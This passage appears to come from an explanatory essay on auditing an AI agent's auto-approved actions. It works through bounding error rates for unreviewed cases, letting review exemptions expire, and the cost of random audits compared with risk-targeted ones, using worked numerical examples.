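Instead of checking more cases, a company can ask how bad the unchecked ones might be. Valdrighi and colleagues do this for rejected loan applicants by assuming a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment changes from one applicant to a similar one. If *x* is an accepted applicant and *z* a rejected one, the chance for *z* lies within

chance for *x* ± (limit × distance between *x* and *z*).

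Suppose the company reviews refunds above $200, and the error rate just above that amount is 3%. If the rate can change by at most half a percentage point per $100, between 2.5% and 3.5% of $100 refunds are wrong, so they need review too. If it can change by two points per $100, the range is 1% to 5%, and the company can't tell whether they need review. The calculation fails if smaller refunds go through different software.

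Valdrighi and colleagues build such ranges into the refitting. For each rejected applicant, they penalize the model by approximately the highest average penalty that any repayment rate in the range would produce. For accepted applicants, they use the real outcomes. This keeps rejected applicants in the refitting. Leaving them out led to the wrong extreme in the paper's two-group example.

They prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the stable solution that a lender with all the labels would reach. In the long run, the distance is at most

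κ / (1 − η),

where κ is the largest gap that the missing labels can create in one refit, and η, which must be below 1, reflects how strongly applicants respond to the model. If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the model ends up no more than 0.2 away. Narrower ranges and fewer rejections make κ smaller. The proof ignores sampling error, and the model may keep moving within that distance instead of settling.

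In their lending simulation, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points. The method's average loss closely matched that of a lender that had every label. Setting the limit 50% too high left the loss unchanged to three decimal places, although it increased the model's distance from the stable solution from 0.21 to 0.28.

The limit can't be estimated from accepted applicants alone, so Valdrighi and colleagues used 2,000 applicants accepted at random. Their estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15, yet the loss rose by only 0.001. The method therefore worked well with a rough estimate, but a company without trustworthy expert knowledge of the limit would still need random checks to get one before it could use the method in their place.

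### Exemptions that expire

Auto-approval is an exemption from review that continues unless someone ends it. In SigmaHQ's security rules, an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. With an expiry date, review resumes unless someone renews the exemption.

The company can calculate from its audits when the exemption should end. Suppose 540 clean audits put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.55%, and the company assumes that the rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The bound plus the assumed rise reaches the 2% threshold when the audits are on average 14½ months old, so the exemption should end by then. It should end immediately if the company replaces the agent's model.

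Expiry dates without audits leave long gaps between checks. If the company reviews 149 messages once a year and then renews the exemption, a fault that appears the next day can go undetected for almost a year. Spreading the same 149 checks randomly over 12,000 messages could reveal it much sooner. An expiry date also achieves nothing if a manager renews every exemption without looking at the evidence.

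### Whether random checks waste attention

Most random audits only confirm that an action was safe. Reviewers could have spent that time on suspicious actions, and reviewing a long series of safe ones may make them less alert.

Choosing audits at random has a modest cost in the running example. Suppose reviewers check 180 auto-approved actions a month before the actions take effect. If they choose the actions at random and 1% are errors, the checks prevent $90 of losses. Checking the 180 riskiest-looking actions instead would prevent $180 if 2% of those were errors. Random selection therefore costs the company $90 a month, or $1,080 a year. Wrongly auto-approving 1,000 messages a month costs $500 a month more than reviewing them, so random selection recovers its cost if the audits help end one such mistake about two months sooner each year.

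A compromise is to audit riskier actions more often. Henderson and colleagues tested a similar method, adaptive sampling, on tax returns. A more cautious setting of that method gave up $1 million of the $41.5 million in extra tax and reduced the spread of the agency's yearly estimates from 31% to 24.5%. An estimate based only on the random tenth of an otherwise greedy programme was also unbiased in principle, but had a spread of 37.4%.

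A defensible error rate is also valuable in itself. US government guidelines from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. An agency can't meet that standard by checking only suspicious cases, however much money it recovers.

The objection is much stronger for rare types of action. If the agent performs one type 20 times a month, auditing 2% of them at random would take 31 years to produce 149 audits. Reviewing all 20 costs $20 a month and is a better use of attention than a random sample too small to support any decision.
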